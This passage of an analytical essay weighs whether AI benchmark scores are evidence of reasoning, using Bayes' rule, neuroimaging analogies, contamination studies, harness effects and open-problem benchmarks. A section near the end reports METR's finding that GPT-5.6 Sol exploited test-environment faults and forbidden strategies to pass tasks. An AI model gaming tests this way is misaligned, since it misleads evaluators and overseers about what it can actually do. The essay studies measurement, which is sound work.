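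The same calculation is easier to picture with 100 models, 20 of which can reason. Of those 20, 18 pass. Of the 80 that can't reason, 48 pass in the first case and 4 in the second. So 18 of the 66 models that pass can reason in the first case, and 18 of 22 in the second. A passing model's score looks the same in both cases, and nobody can tell from it how many models that can't reason would also have passed.

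Making the test fairer to capable models hardly helps. If they were certain to pass, the likelihood ratio in the first case would rise only from 1.5 to 1.67. A test that most capable models fail can still give strong evidence. If 30% of them pass and only 1% of the others do, the likelihood ratio is 30. As long as right answers are more probable from a model that can reason than from one that can't, the score gives inductive support, even if the premise "if the model can reason, it will answer correctly" is false.

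Under Bayes' rule, critics who point out that a model could have passed by some other route also need to estimate how probable that route is. The 60% is an average over all the ways a model might lack the capacity, weighted by their probability. A rival explanation that guarantees a pass but applies to only 1% of the models without the capacity contributes one percentage point. Block's conversation machine would pass every time but contributes nothing, because nobody can build it. Stored answers to a published benchmark are far more likely and can contribute a lot.

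### Why a hundred answers may count as one

The likelihood ratios of several right answers can be multiplied only if the answers are independent of one another once we know whether the model has the capacity. If 100 right answers met this condition and each had a likelihood ratio of 1.5, their combined ratio would be 1.5¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁷, enough to outweigh even strong doubts. A rival explanation that covers all the items breaks this condition.

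The formula for Maya's apples solves every version of her problem without any reasoning by the program. Suppose that all 100 problems are of this kind, and that 60% of the models that can't reason use the formula and get every problem right. The other 40% guess, with a one-in-ten chance of being right on each problem. Suppose also, for simplicity, that a model that can reason gets every problem right.

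The first right answer then has a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.64, and raises the probability of reasoning from 0.2 to 0.28. A model that can't reason but gets the first problem right probably has the formula, so it has a 94% chance of getting the second right, and if it does, a more than 99% chance of getting the third right. All 100 answers together have a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.6, which brings the probability to 0.29, so the last 99 add little more than one percentage point. They rule out guessing, but even another thousand right answers to problems of the same kind wouldn't be evidence against the formula.

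Suppose we add one problem in which Maya also eats an apple. The formula gives the wrong answer to this problem, but we can allow a 5% chance that a model relying on it answers correctly anyway. If the model succeeds, the probability that it is reasoning rises from 0.29 to 0.89. Polya noticed the same thing in mathematics. Verifying a consequence of a conjecture makes the conjecture much more credible if the consequence is very different from those already verified, but only a little more credible if it resembles them.

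The jump to 0.89 depends on the formula being the only serious alternative explanation left. If some models have a second formula that allows for eaten apples, success on the extra problem supports the claim less.

### The same inference in brain imaging

Neuroscientists have had this argument about functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures local activity in people's brains while they do a task. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, complained of an "epidemic" of reverse inference, in which researchers see activity in a brain region and conclude that a mental process is occurring because other studies found the region active during that process. In one of his examples, people playing an economic game could punish players who had defected. The dorsal striatum, a brain region, became active when the punishment was effective, and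 the researchers inferred that punishing others is rewarding. Poldrack admits that nearly every imaging paper, including his own, uses reverse inference to explain activity that nobody had predicted.

He calls this affirming the consequent, and notes that the argument would be valid if the region were active only when the process was engaged. But neuroscientists are looking for mechanisms and don't need deductive certainty, so he proposes using Bayes' rule. To apply it, he had to estimate how often a region is active when the process is engaged and when it isn't. He searched BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers, for activity in a 20-millimetre cube in Broca's area, which is often associated with language.

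Of the 869 comparisons that involved language, 166 (19%) showed activity in the area, compared with 199 (8%) of the 2,353 that didn't. The likelihood ratio is about 2.3, which would raise a prior probability of 0.5 to 0.69, or one of 0.2 to about 0.36. Poldrack cites a convention that treats ratios between 1 and 3 as weak evidence. Activity in the area was still some evidence of language, even though "If language is involved, this area is active" was false for four-fifths of the language comparisons. The ratio also depended on the size of the region chosen, and was 4.5 for a cube 4 millimetres wide but only 1.7 for one 40 millimetres wide.

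Poldrack cautions that these figures rely on coarse categories of experiment, such as "language" and "memory", which probably don't match the mind's real divisions. He also suggests raising the prior with separate evidence, for instance by checking whether people's response times point to the same process as the scans. Commentators outside the field have been less careful. In 2011, The New York Times printed an article that took activity in the insula, another brain region, as a sign that people love their iPhones. Poldrack and 44 other neuroscientists objected in a letter that insula activity could reflect any of several mental processes, and that studies of decision making link it more often with negative emotions than with positive ones.

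Poldrack adds in the 2006 paper that inferences from behaviour suffer from the same problem, so the remedy should also apply to AI systems. A large obstacle is that nobody has a collection of AI systems labelled as able or unable to reason, since that is what the dispute is about. Poldrack had labelled experiments for his count of how often Broca's area was active without language. Researchers can run a program that plainly can't reason, such as the formula for Maya's apples, and see whether it passes. This tells them how often such a program succeeds, but not how probable it is that a given language model works the same way.

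### Good fits and severe tests

Psychologists have a related habit of trusting a theory because it fits their data closely, which Roberts and Pashler called a mistake in *How persuasive is a good fit?* (2000). Many theories have parameters that the researcher adjusts to match the results. To judge a fit, a reader needs to know three things that the fit itself doesn't show: what results the theory couldn't have fitted, how firmly the data rule those results out, and whether any other result was likely in the first place.

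Claims about capacities can be just as adjustable. Someone who holds that a model can reason may take a score of 95 as confirmation, but explain a score of 40 by saying that the model reasons inconsistently or that the instructions were unclear. If "can reason" allows for both scores, it doesn't make either very probable. Suppose the probability of a pass under such a loose claim is 0.3 instead of 0.9. Even on the test that only 5% of the other models pass, the likelihood ratio is then 6 instead of 18, and the claim's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.6 instead of 0.82.

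Roberts and Pashler said they knew of no lasting theory that had first won support from good fits alone. Rodgers and Rowe offered six counterexamples, including Kepler's work. Roberts and Pashler answered in *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)* that Kepler's theory was a case of good practice, because it was clear which observations would have contradicted it. In their view, a fit supports a theory only if the theory could plausibly have failed to fit. Vanpaemel's (2020) *Strong theory testing using the prior predictive and the data prior* starts from the same requirement.

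The philosopher Deborah Mayo has built a general account of evidence on a similar idea. According to Mayo (2024), we have evidence for a claim only to the extent that it has passed a test that would probably have found flaws in it if there were any. She calls this probability the test's severity. On the simple pass-or-fail version of the word problems, the severity is 0.4 if 60% of the models that can't reason would pass, and 0.95 if only 5% would. Pfungst's trials with questions that nobody present could answer were severe tests. The earlier inspection of Hans was a severe test for deliberate tricks but not for unintended cues, so a test's severity has to be judged separately for each way the claim might be false.

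A success also supports the claim less when testers make several attempts and report only the best. Mayo (2025) cites a worry that flexible methods make it easy for researchers to find impressive but spurious effects. Suppose a developer words the instructions ten ways and publishes only the best score. If a model that can't reason has a 5% chance of passing on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has about a 40% chance of passing at least once, while a model that can reason is almost certain to. The likelihood ratio falls from 18 to about 2.5, and the published pass raises the probability that the model can reason from 0.2 to 0.38. A reader who doesn't know about the other nine attempts will think the probability is 0.82.

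A claim can pass a severe test and still be improbable. Mayo (2019) argues in *Severe Testing* that being well tested is a different goal from being highly probable. If someone gives a claim a prior probability of 0.001 and it passes the test with a likelihood ratio of 18, its probability is still under 0.02. On Mayo's account, the claim has nonetheless passed a severe test, and she wouldn't ask for a prior. Doing without a prior has some appeal when nobody can agree on one. But a person who has to decide whether to believe that the model can reason, or whether to rely on it, will want to know more than how well the claim has been tested.

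### The rule that behaviour is no evidence

Some critics seem to go further and advise giving behavioural tests no weight unless there is a theoretical reason to expect the capacity, because people readily see minds, even in simple chatbots. Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, finds this rule in work by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller and by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, and argues that it has absurd consequences. He is concerned with safety evaluations, in which testers look for signs that a model can, say, deceive people, and which there would be little point in running if behaviour were no evidence of an underlying ability.

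Rushing first considers a cruder version, on which success is never evidence for the capacity but failure is always evidence against it. No consistent set of probabilities allows this. The probability someone holds before a test has to equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold after it, weighted by how likely each result is. In the earlier example where 60% of the models that can't reason pass, a pass has a 0.66 chance and raises the probability of the capacity to 0.27, while a failure has a 0.34 chance and lowers it to 0.06. The weighted average is 0.2, the starting probability. So if failure would lower the probability, success must raise it, though possibly not by much. If failure has only a 2% chance and would refute the capacity outright, success raises the probability from 0.2 to just 0.204.

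His main target is a more careful version. Let A be the theoretical feature that critics think matters, such as symbol grounding, which is a connection between words and the things they refer to. C and E still stand for the capacity and the pass. Rushing turns the rule into four conditions:

1. P(C | E) = P(C). On its own, a pass makes no difference to the probability of the capacity.
2. P(C | E, A) > P(C | A). If the system is known to have the feature, a pass raises that probability.
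3. P(C | not E, not A) < P(C | not A). If the system is known to lack the feature, a failure lowers it.
4. P(C | E, A) > P(C | E). Among systems that pass, learning that one has the feature raises it further.

From these he derives P(A | not E) > P(A | E), which means that failing the test is better evidence of the feature than passing it. The proof starts by writing the probability of the capacity as a weighted average over systems with and without the feature:

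P(C | E) = P(A | E) × P(C | A, E) + P(not A | E) × P(C | not A, E)

P(C | not E) = P(A | not E) × P(C | A, not E) + P(not A | not E) × P(C | not A, not E)

By condition 1, the two totals are equal. By conditions 2 and 3, the capacity is more probable after a pass than after a failure, whether or not the system has the feature. By condition 4, among systems that pass, those with the feature are more likely to have the capacity. If a pass made the feature more probable, or left its probability unchanged, the first total would be larger than the second. Since the totals are equal, a pass must make the feature less probable.

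In a made-up example, a system with the feature has a 0.9 probability of having the capacity if it passes and 0.6 if it fails. For a system without the feature, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.1. A pass makes no overall difference if, say, the feature has a probability of 0.2 after a pass and 0.64 after a failure, because the probability of the capacity is then 0.42 either way. As Rushing says, this is a bizarre way to think. It implies that a rubbish bin's failure to answer questions makes it more likely to have symbol grounding, and that a student's answers make the student less likely to have it.

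The derivation is correct, so critics who want to avoid the conclusion have to reject a condition. Rushing argues that rejecting condition 2, 3 or 4 would commit them to something just as strange, such as thinking that a table is more likely to understand language because it fails to reply. For condition 3, he overlooks a natural alternative, which is that the feature is necessary for the capacity, as many critics think. A system without the feature then has zero probability of understanding, and failing the test doesn't change that. But this doesn't save the rule, because once the terms for systems without the feature are set to zero, the first two conditions are enough to imply Rushing's conclusion.

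Condition 1 is the one critics can reject, and I doubt they ever held it. In the passages Rushing quotes, Bender and her co-authors say that language models learn from text alone and so have no access to meaning. That claim is about systems they believe lack the feature. It amounts to P(C | E, not A) = P(C | not A), which is compatible with a pass being evidence for someone who isn't sure whether the feature is present. A critic can hold this view without odd results, but their case against the model then rests on their theory of what understanding requires and their confidence that the model doesn't meet the requirement. If someone doubts either of these, the critic can't dismiss the model's answers simply by saying that behaviour is never evidence.

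Rushing also attacks a weaker rule, on which behaviour provides very little evidence without a theoretical reason. He says that its defenders will usually face the same absurdity or have to believe that passing is extremely common. This argument is less successful. A critic might give the feature a 2% chance, and think that 90% of systems with it would pass, along with 60% of those without it. A pass then raises the probability of the feature to about 3%, and a failure lowers it to about 0.5%, as they should. If the capacity requires the feature, the probability of the capacity after a pass can't exceed that 3%. The pass therefore provides only slight support, even though passing isn't especially common.

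Part of the problem is that Rushing measures evidence by how much it changes a claim's probability. By that measure, even a very good test provides "very little" evidence for a claim that started out improbable. The likelihood ratio measures the quality of the test separately from the claim's initial probability.

His positive advice is easier to accept. People should weigh a success by considering how each of their theories explains it and how much they trust each theory. An unexpected success should also change their confidence in the theories. If a critic's theory implies that systems without symbol grounding will fail some test, and a language model passes it, the critic has to consider that the model may have grounding or that the theory is wrong.

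### Whether the formal objection carries over

Guest and Martin claim that moving to probabilities doesn't avoid their objection, because probabilistic inference also makes assumptions about how causes and effects are related, and those assumptions can be false. They are right about the numbers used in the calculation. If a 5% pass rate for systems without the capacity is invented, the probability of 0.82 that Bayes' rule produces from it is worthless. Multiple realisability is a reason to suspect that the real pass rate is higher.

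But a correlation supports the claim if it is more probable for models that do what humans do than for models that don't, even if the conditional that Guest and Martin reject is false. If doing what humans do guarantees the correlation, as they allow, Polya's pattern applies, and a correlation that wasn't already certain lends the claim some support. The support may be tiny if almost any well-trained network would show the correlation. Their objection is therefore a good reason to demand an estimate of how often other kinds of network would succeed, but it doesn't show that success is no evidence.

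### Priors and extraordinary claims

Roitblat writes that there is no a priori reason to think computers have human-like intelligence, so concluding that they do requires strong evidence. This is a version of the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, which the odds form of Bayes' rule makes precise. The table shows how confident people with different priors should be after a system passes a test once.

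| Probability before the test | After a pass with likelihood ratio 1.5 | After a pass with likelihood ratio 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0015 | 0.018 |
| 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.49 |
| 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.95 |

Two people can agree about how good a test is and still disagree about whether the model can reason, because they started with different probabilities that it can. Someone who starts at 0.2 needs a likelihood ratio of 36 to reach 0.9, and someone who starts at 0.001 needs one of about 9,000.

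Roitblat's remark doesn't by itself justify a prior as low as 0.001, because having no reason to believe a claim isn't a reason to think it very improbable. The prior should also depend on the claim. "This model has human-like general intelligence" deserves a much lower prior than "this model can work through short arithmetic problems of kinds it hasn't seen". A critic who picks a tiny prior because the first claim is extraordinary can't use that prior against someone who makes only the second claim.

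Roitblat's better point is that an examiner giving a child an intelligence test assumes the child has human intelligence and wants to know how much, whereas the question for a machine is whether it has any. Vocabulary is a fair indicator in children because it tends to go with other abilities, but a model's designers determine its vocabulary. This matters for the likelihood ratio as much as for the prior, because psychologists have learned from testing people what a high score usually goes with, and that experience doesn't show how often a machine without the ability would get the same score.

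A low prior also doesn't excuse anyone from updating. Three passes with a likelihood ratio of 18 each would raise the probability from 0.001 to about 0.85, as long as the three tests aren't open to the same rival explanation. The prior for each test should include the results of earlier ones, so a critic who returns to 0.001 each time is ignoring evidence. The exception is a prior of exactly zero, which no result can change. People who accept Searle's argument that running a program is never enough for understanding hold such a prior about programs, and only a philosophical argument could change their minds.

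Rival explanations have prior probabilities too. A model is quite likely to have stored the answers to a famous benchmark, but much less likely to have stored the answers to problems that someone wrote this morning. If stored answers would produce a perfect score as reliably as reasoning would, the likelihood ratio between the two explanations is 1, and the score doesn't change their relative odds.

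## Stored and supplied answers

The chance that a model has stored an answer depends on where the question came from. Most benchmarks are public, and people copy their questions and answers into papers, tutorials and forum posts. Developers gather training text from the web in bulk, so test items can end up in it by accident. Researchers call the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data "contamination".

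Training on a question and its answer makes the words of the answer more probable after the words of the question. If the text appears often enough, a model may reproduce it word for word. When the effect is weaker, a model may lean towards the right answer without being able to recite the solution, or it may have learned a worked solution that also fits a similar question with different numbers.

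### Detecting contamination

The most direct check is to search the training data for text that overlaps with the benchmark. Zhang, Da and colleagues note in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) that developers commonly delete training text that shares too many runs of consecutive words with a test. Searching for overlap misses paraphrases, and outsiders can rarely do it because they don't have the training data. Some benchmark designers add a canary string, a unique marker that lets developers find and remove the benchmark's files. The marker doesn't help once somebody has copied the questions without it.

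Outsiders can instead prompt a model to complete test items from memory, or measure the probability it assigns to their exact wording. They can also compare its score on the published items with its score on items it can't have seen because they are newly written, have had their numbers changed, or are based on events after its training ended.

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. In one of these, James writes a three-page letter to two friends twice a week, and the question is how many pages he writes in a year (624). By June 2024 the best models scored over 95%. To find out how much of this success came from memory, Zhang and colleagues had people write 1,205 new problems of the same kind, called GSM1k, without help from any language model.

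A lower score on the new problems would mean little if they were harder, so the researchers compared the difficulty of the two sets. When people were shown four GSM8K problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.83% of the time, and guessing would give 20%. Other people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes, and 4.36 new ones. Two language models whose training data predated GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

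The largest drop among the other models was 8% on the new problems. Most models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them, while the GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of GSM8K also tended to drop more (r² = 0.36 for the rank correlation), as one would expect if they had partly memorised it. But Phi-2, which dropped by 6%, still solved more than half of the new problems, and stored answers can't explain how models solved those.

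Zhang and colleagues doubt that the best models showed no drop simply because their developers cleaned the training data more carefully. Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family that showed no drop, and they think Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. They think strong enough models learn elementary reasoning even when the test has leaked into their training data. That may be right, but the GSM1k results can't rule out stored methods. GSM1k's writers worked from GSM8K examples, so a model with a stored formula for each common type of problem would do well on both sets.

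### Changing the numbers

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers but the same steps. They also made harder versions with two extra clauses, and versions with a statement that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one question with such a statement, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The total is 190, but two models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

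The researchers tested 25 models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of them.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models can't really reason and instead try to reproduce steps from their training data. The new names and numbers test for stored answers, because a model that had only stored the original answers would fail when the numbers changed. GPT-4o's score hardly dropped. The irrelevant statements test whether a model has learned to turn every number in a question into an arithmetical operation. Such a model could still answer correctly when the numbers changed, but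 it would subtract the small kiwis. This habit would explain many of the errors well, but it can't explain how o1-preview got 77% of the questions with irrelevant statements right.

The smaller drops may not need to be explained by memory either. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the comparison of original and changed questions with 20 of the 25 models. Fifty versions of one question, like the many versions of Maya's problem, aren't independent evidence. After allowing for this, they found that performance changed significantly in only 8 of the 20 models. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and allowing for that removed the significance in half of the remaining cases. For five of the eight models, the effect was not significant with any of four other prompt wordings.

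A drop that isn't statistically significant may still be real, and 100 original questions are too few to detect a small one reliably. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results wouldn't be significant under different statistical assumptions, though they don't think this matters much. Długosz and colleagues didn't re-test the questions with extra clauses or irrelevant statements, where the drops were far larger.

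GPT-4o and o1-preview date from 2024, and Długosz and colleagues tested only models from the original study. Tests of somewhat later models changed more than the numbers in the problems. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) used a program to generate new problems with adjustable difficulty. Models such as o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed once the difficulty was high enough, though the tasks were meant to be easy, if tedious, for people. *GSM-Agent* (2025) adapted GSM8K so that a model had to search for the facts it needed, and o3 got 68% right and GPT-5 got 67%. These models can't have been relying only on stored answers to the original questions, but their errors may have come from long calculations or poor searching. The scores also can't be used to judge the models of 2026.

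### An audit of a coding benchmark

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks taken from 12 open-source projects. The model receives a description of a fault and the code from before it was fixed. It passes if its own fix satisfies tests that it can't see. Models are commonly trained on open-source code, so the original programmers' fixes are likely to be in the training data.

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 hadn't consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. Some tests rejected correct fixes for not using a particular function name that the description never mentioned. Others checked for features that nobody had asked for.

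OpenAI also had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over up to 15 turns to see what they remembered of the benchmark's tasks. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's identification number. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected how much of it a model had seen in training, and stopped reporting scores.

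Bad tests make the score too low and contamination makes it too high, but the two problems also interact. One test required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the task description didn't explicitly call for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning contained information about the parameter from the software's later history. A good programmer without that information would probably have failed, so passing this test is evidence of memory but hardly any evidence of programming skill.

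The 59.4% comes to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark. If no model could pass those tasks without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. The auditors chose tasks that o3 found hard, so the flaw rate shouldn't be extended to the other 362. OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, on which it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. In a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken too.

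### Breaking the rules of the test

A model can also succeed by bypassing the task instead of doing it. METR, a non-profit research group, ran into this when it tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, then estimated the length of task that the model completes half the time. Length here means the time a person would need. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) warns readers not to mistake the time horizon for how long the model can keep running.

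METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits faults in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same way. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
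| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

Each treatment has a cost. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may underestimate its ability. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving the attempts out avoids both mistakes, but METR then had no data for several of the long tasks that tell it most. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores and the general trend to judge that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says that it didn't change its conclusions as a result.)

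Getting round a test may take considerable skill, so these attempts are evidence of some ability, but they aren't good evidence of the ability the tasks were meant to measure.

### Test harnesses

Testers connect a model to a task through a program called a harness, which passes information to the model and carries out its replies. Even when everyone follows the rules, the choice of harness can change the score a great deal. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal without instructions. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

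The lower score came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which gives every company's models the same simple interface. Between moves, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning, and condenses long conversations instead of dropping the oldest parts. With this harness, Astra scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that this is 34 points above its best score with the Standard harness.

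OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out each game afresh after every move because the official harness discarded its reasoning. Letting the model keep its reasoning and condense its history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but its explanation fits what ARC Prize later found with Astra.

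The extra help Astra received was memory of its own earlier thinking, and nobody gave it the rules of the games. The 99.9% is good evidence that Astra can work out how an unfamiliar game operates, and the 62.7% may partly reflect forgetting. The Standard score is better for comparing companies' models, and ARC Prize also thinks that a system with truly general intelligence should be able to manage with that harness. Comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness mixes a difference between models with a difference between harnesses. TNW admits that it published this comparison.

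### How much the designers contribute

Roitblat thinks models depend on human help much more than this. People choose the training data, the network design, the training task and the measure of success, and they often write the prompt. He argues that the machine only has to adjust numbers until the error is small. He calls this dependence "anthropogenic debt", and compares the model to someone who drives nearly all of a marathon course and then walks across the finish line.

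One of his examples is a program for Bongard problems, in which the solver sees two groups of drawings and has to say what feature separates them. The feature could be almost anything. The program's author, Kharagorgiev, changed the task so that the program only had to decide which of two pictures belonged with a group, and first trained it on a million images made from 24 basic shapes. The program did reasonably well, but its success shows little about whether a program can handle the open-ended part of the problem, which Kharagorgiev had removed.

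In a study of medical diagnosis, researchers compared a language model working alone with doctors, some of whom could use the same model. Roitblat notes that the researchers had spent a long time refining the prompt they used when the model worked alone, while the doctors who used it wrote theirs in a few minutes. He attributes the difference in results to the quality of the prompts.

These are fair criticisms, but much of the help he lists wouldn't produce any particular answer. Choosing the number of layers in a network doesn't supply the number of apples Maya has. People don't design their own brains or write their own textbooks either, and teachers usually choose the exam questions. The adjustments made in training are simple, but the trained model need not do only simple things, just as natural selection is a simple process that produced complex organisms.

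Outside help should count against a claim when it does the part of the work that the claim credits to the system. One way to check is to set new problems after the help has stopped. A model that depends on people labelling each pattern in a test will fail on a pattern they haven't labelled, but a system that people have only built to learn may still succeed. Whether help counts against a claim also depends on the capacity in question. Roitblat asks about general intelligence, which for him includes finding a problem worth solving and deciding how to represent it, so a human who does those things for the model has done part of what he wants to test. The same help wouldn't count against the narrower claim that the model can solve word problems other people have written.

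### Problems without a known answer

Roitblat also predicted in 2025 that models of the current kind couldn't solve insight problems for which nobody knew the answer. He says these problems can be solved only through an insight that changes how the solver sees them. For example, suppose someone removes two opposite corner squares from a chessboard and asks whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. Trying arrangements could take a very long time. But each domino covers one black square and one white one, and the missing corners are the same colour, so it can't be done. A model can give this solution because people have published it.

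The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved mathematical problems, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester keeps a list of them online. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a benchmark of 68 problems that Bloom chose from 652 open ones for their interest and difficulty. The AI system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents the benchmark as a way to replace scattered success stories with a fixed list of problems and a fixed budget.

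Each model gets one attempt at each problem, with $300 and 72 hours of working time. Adamczewski and Bloom tested five systems, and GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%). Epoch AI (2026) later counted 17 problems that somebody had solved, with or without AI. According to the published dates, the training data of every model Epoch had evaluated by 29 October 2026 ended before the first of those solutions. So Astra can't have stored its two answers unless someone had solved those problems earlier without Bloom and Epoch noticing.

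In October 2025, OpenAI's then vice president of science, Kevin Weil, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Bloom, who keeps a list of the problems, objected that GPT-5 had found published solutions he hadn't known about. He had marked the problems "open" only because he didn't know of a solution, though finding the published ones was useful.

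OpenAI's announcement of ten mathematical results by Astra, which SiliconANGLE covered in August 2026, had stronger support because it came with Lean proofs. The results included counterexamples that settled two Erdős problems. Lean can confirm that a proof is correct without anyone having to trust the model, but mathematicians still have to check that the Lean statement means the same as the original problem and judge whether the result is important. None of the ten had been peer reviewed at the time. An announcement of successes also omits the number of failures, whereas on FrontierMath Erdős the 66 problems that Astra failed to solve count in Astra's score.

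If the two solutions hold up, models can solve problems that nobody had solved before. This counts against Roitblat's prediction but may not refute it, because it was about problems that need insight, and he could reply that these two turned out not to need any. To keep the prediction testable, he would have to say in advance which open problems need insight. Otherwise he could explain away every success the same way.

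Human help could also explain some published results. In September 2026, Epoch AI changed its rules for crediting collaborations between people and AI on a separate set of open problems. Human help is a poor explanation of Astra's score on the Erdős benchmark, where the systems work autonomously, though people chose the problems and translated them into Lean.

A more serious rival explanation is that the model combines techniques from published mathematics, tries many candidate proofs and uses Lean to reject the invalid ones. Each technique could be in the training data even though the proof isn't. But the number of possible proofs grows very fast with their length, much as the number of conversations did for Block's machine, and $300 wouldn't pay for trying them blindly, so the model must favour promising steps. Many people would call that mathematical reasoning, while others would call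 it a very good sense of which steps usually follow which in published proofs. A proof that passes Lean's check is compatible with both descriptions.

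## Corpus statistics and shortcuts

A model can also use regularities it has learned from text to answer a question nobody has written before, even when its training data contain neither the answer nor a worked solution. For example, some words tend to occur together, and people who write test questions have habits they don't notice. Many of the shortcuts that let a system pass a test without having the capacity being tested rely on such regularities.

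### Winograd schemas

The puzzles about councilmen and demonstrators are called Winograd schemas. Each comes in two versions that differ by one word, and changing that word changes what the pronoun refers to. This defeats some obvious tricks, because a program that ignores the changed word, such as one that always picks the first group mentioned, will get exactly one version right.

A program that looks only at the word "feared" or "advocated" might get both versions of the sentence right, as Roitblat suggests. Suppose a corpus contains 300 passages in which officials fear violence and 100 in which protesters do, along with 20 in which officials advocate violence and 400 in which protesters do. A program that picks the group with the higher count will choose the councilmen for "feared" and the demonstrators for "advocated", without using the fact that the councilmen refused the demonstrators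 a permit. Given "The demonstrators refused to meet the councilmen because they feared violence", it would wrongly choose the councilmen again.

These counts are invented, since Roitblat gives none and says only that there might be such an association. A program could also rely on a richer pattern. For instance, when one group turns another down "because they feared" something, the group that refuses is usually the one afraid. The program would then get the reversed sentence right as well. It seems wrong to call this a shortcut, because knowing who is likely to be afraid in such a situation is part of the common sense that the puzzle was meant to test, even if the program learned it by reading.

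Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues tried to remove simple associations when they built WinoGrande in 2019. They paid people online to write new pairs of sentences, and used a language model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers. They trained many simple classifiers to predict the answers from these numbers and dropped the problems that the classifiers most often got right. Such classifiers are too simple to work out who would fear what, so a problem they can solve probably contains an association that reveals the answer.

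The councilmen example comes from the older set of puzzles, so anyone explaining the WinoGrande scores this way would have to show that similar associations survived the filter. Some may have, since the filter catches only what those classifiers could detect, and a stronger model might pick up subtler cues. Roitblat is right that nobody has fully established that probabilities can't explain the scores, but he hasn't shown that they do.

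### Answering without reading the argument

For some tests, researchers have found the shortcut and measured how well it works. One is the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, in which a system is given a claim, a reason for it and two possible assumptions, and must choose the one that makes the reason support the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

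*The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), which introduced the test, reported that its neural models learned nothing useful when the training set also contained a reversed version of each argument. It concluded that nobody could solve the task just from which words and phrases occur. That conclusion is close to a necessity premise, and it rested on the failure of a few early models.

BERT, a Google language model that researchers trained further for particular tasks, scored 77% in its best run, compared with an average of about 80% for people without training. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, found this suspicious because nobody had given BERT the world knowledge that the arguments seemed to require. They found that when only one of the two assumptions contained the word "not", it was the right one 61% of the time.

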